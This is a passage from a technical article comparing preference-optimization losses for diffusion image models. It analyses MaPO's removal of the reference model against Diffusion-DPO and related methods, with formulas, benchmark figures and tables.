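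A test on unfamiliar prompts is more informative. After training on animal prompts, D3PO scored 5.20 for aesthetics and 0.13 on ImageReward when tested on Pick-a-Pic prompts, slightly below plain SD 1.5's 5.28 and 0.14. The full RDPO method scored 5.77 and 0.25, but it also includes the new ranking of steps, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

### Removing the reference

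Hong and colleagues, who developed MaPO, argue that the reference hinders learning when the preference data look unlike what the model generates, a situation they call reference mismatch.

Diffusion-DPO trains the model to increase the winner's probability relative to the reference by more than the loser's, but the winner can still end up less likely than the loser. Suppose the winners are cartoons and the reference gives them log-probabilities 20 nats below those of the losers, which are realistic pictures. At a beta of 0.1 and a 73 percent preference, the target margin is 10 nats, so a model that meets it exactly still gives the cartoon a log-probability 10 nats lower than the realistic picture. If the reference already gives the winners higher probability, Hong and colleagues expect further training to add little.

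A lower beta should solve the cartoon problem, since a beta of 0.01 raises the target margin to 100 nats. Hong and colleagues reply that lowering beta tends to damage image quality, and in their own small sweep it did not bring out the cartoon style. They therefore drop the reference and train on

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{MaPO}} = \ell_\theta(x^w) - \beta\log\sigma\Big(T\big[\phi(x^w)-\phi(x^l)\big]\Big), \qquad \phi(x)=\frac{\ell_\theta(x)}{e^{\ell_\theta(x)}-1}.$$

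The first term is ordinary denoising training on the winner. The second compares scores $\phi$ that fall from 1 towards 0 as the error $\ell_\theta$ grows. The pseudocode halves the error before computing these scores. Beta, set to 0.05, now controls the balance between the two terms instead of a KL penalty. For small errors, $\phi$ is close to $1-\ell_\theta/2$, so the second term is essentially Diffusion-DPO's loss without the reference's errors.

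In the experiments with 1,000 pairs of a given style, GPT-4o chose MaPO's SDXL images over those from Diffusion-DPO and from fine-tuning on winners at least 73 percent of the time for cartoons and almost always for pixel art. On unsafe prompts, GPT-4o rated MaPO safer than Diffusion-DPO in 87 percent of comparisons. MaPO also took 14.5 percent less time to train because it doesn't run a second model.

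A later version of the paper measures mismatch by how visually different the model's images are from the training images. Hong and colleagues find that MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO grows as the mismatch increases, from cultural representation to safety to cartoon style. The two are nearly tied on general preferences, where the mismatch is smallest. MaPO scores 31.2 on HPSv2.1 and Diffusion-DPO scores 31.1, and both score 22.9 on PickScore, although MaPO leads on aesthetics by 6.34 to 6.03. However, in anonymous voting on the public site Imgsys in June 2024, the earlier MaPO model ranked 7th of 25, while SDXL ranked 18th and Diffusion-DPO 20th.

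These results show that a model can learn well without a reference. They don't show that the reference was what held Diffusion-DPO back, because MaPO also adds the denoising loss on winners. The natural control is Diffusion-DPO with that same extra term. The task with the largest mismatch, teaching SDXL a particular dog or object from a few photographs, comes closest to a test:

| Method | Keeps a reference | Match to the prompt | Match to the object | Aesthetic score |
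|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | no preference loss | 61.60 | 84.69 | 5.91 |
| Direct consistency optimization | yes | 70.45 | 89.12 | 5.92 |
| MaPO | no | 73.60 | 89.51 | 5.97 |

Direct consistency optimization uses a reference model, yet it reproduces the object almost as well as MaPO, which has none. If anchoring to the reference were the main obstacle, the gap between the two methods should have been largest in object reproduction. MaPO's lead is larger in prompt fidelity, but the methods differ in more than the reference, so that lead may have other causes.

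The later version also changes the loss. It raises $\phi$ to the power beta and tests values from 128 to 1,024 on this task. At a denoising error of 0.1, $\phi^{128}$ is about 0.002 and $\phi^{1024}$ is practically zero, so the comparison between winner and loser almost vanishes, leaving fine-tuning on the winner. Hong and colleagues likewise say that a larger beta puts more emphasis on the denoising term. This may be what a task of copying one object needs, but it is weak evidence about preference learning without a reference.

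Besides keeping the model close, the reference corrects for how difficult each image is to denoise. Some images are harder than others, for instance because they contain fine texture. Suppose a detailed winner has an averaged error of 0.12 and a smooth loser 0.10 before training. In Diffusion-DPO, both models start with the same errors, so the difference cancels and the sigmoid factor is 0.5. In the first version of MaPO, the number inside the log-sigmoid is about −4.9 and the factor is 0.99, as it would be for a pair the model had ranked badly wrong. If the smooth image is the winner, the factor is 0.01 and the pair has almost no effect through the preference term. Without the reference, the loss can treat ease of denoising as a sign of quality. SEE-DPO has a milder form of this problem, because its flattened reference cancels only part of the difference.

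### When both errors rise together

Most of these methods do nothing about the joint rise in errors seen in Diffusion-DPO's training logs. The table shows what happens to each loss if both errors rise by the same amount or, for RDPO, if both probabilities fall by the same factor.

| Method | What it acts on | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| SEE-DPO | The shape of the reference | None |
| DMPO | The size of the target margin | None |
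| xDPO, as in the pseudocode | The curve that turns errors into rewards | Falls slightly when the loser's error is the higher of the two relative to the reference |
| RDPO | Losers that are more likely than under the reference | None once the loser is below its reference probability |
| MaPO | The winner's own denoising error | Rises |

Only MaPO resists this kind of decline, through its denoising loss on winners. A method with a reference can also use such a loss, as *Reg-DPO* does. MaPO's denoising term protects the model's ability to generate images like the winners. Because MaPO has no reference in its loss, nothing protects what the pretrained model did well that the winners don't show.
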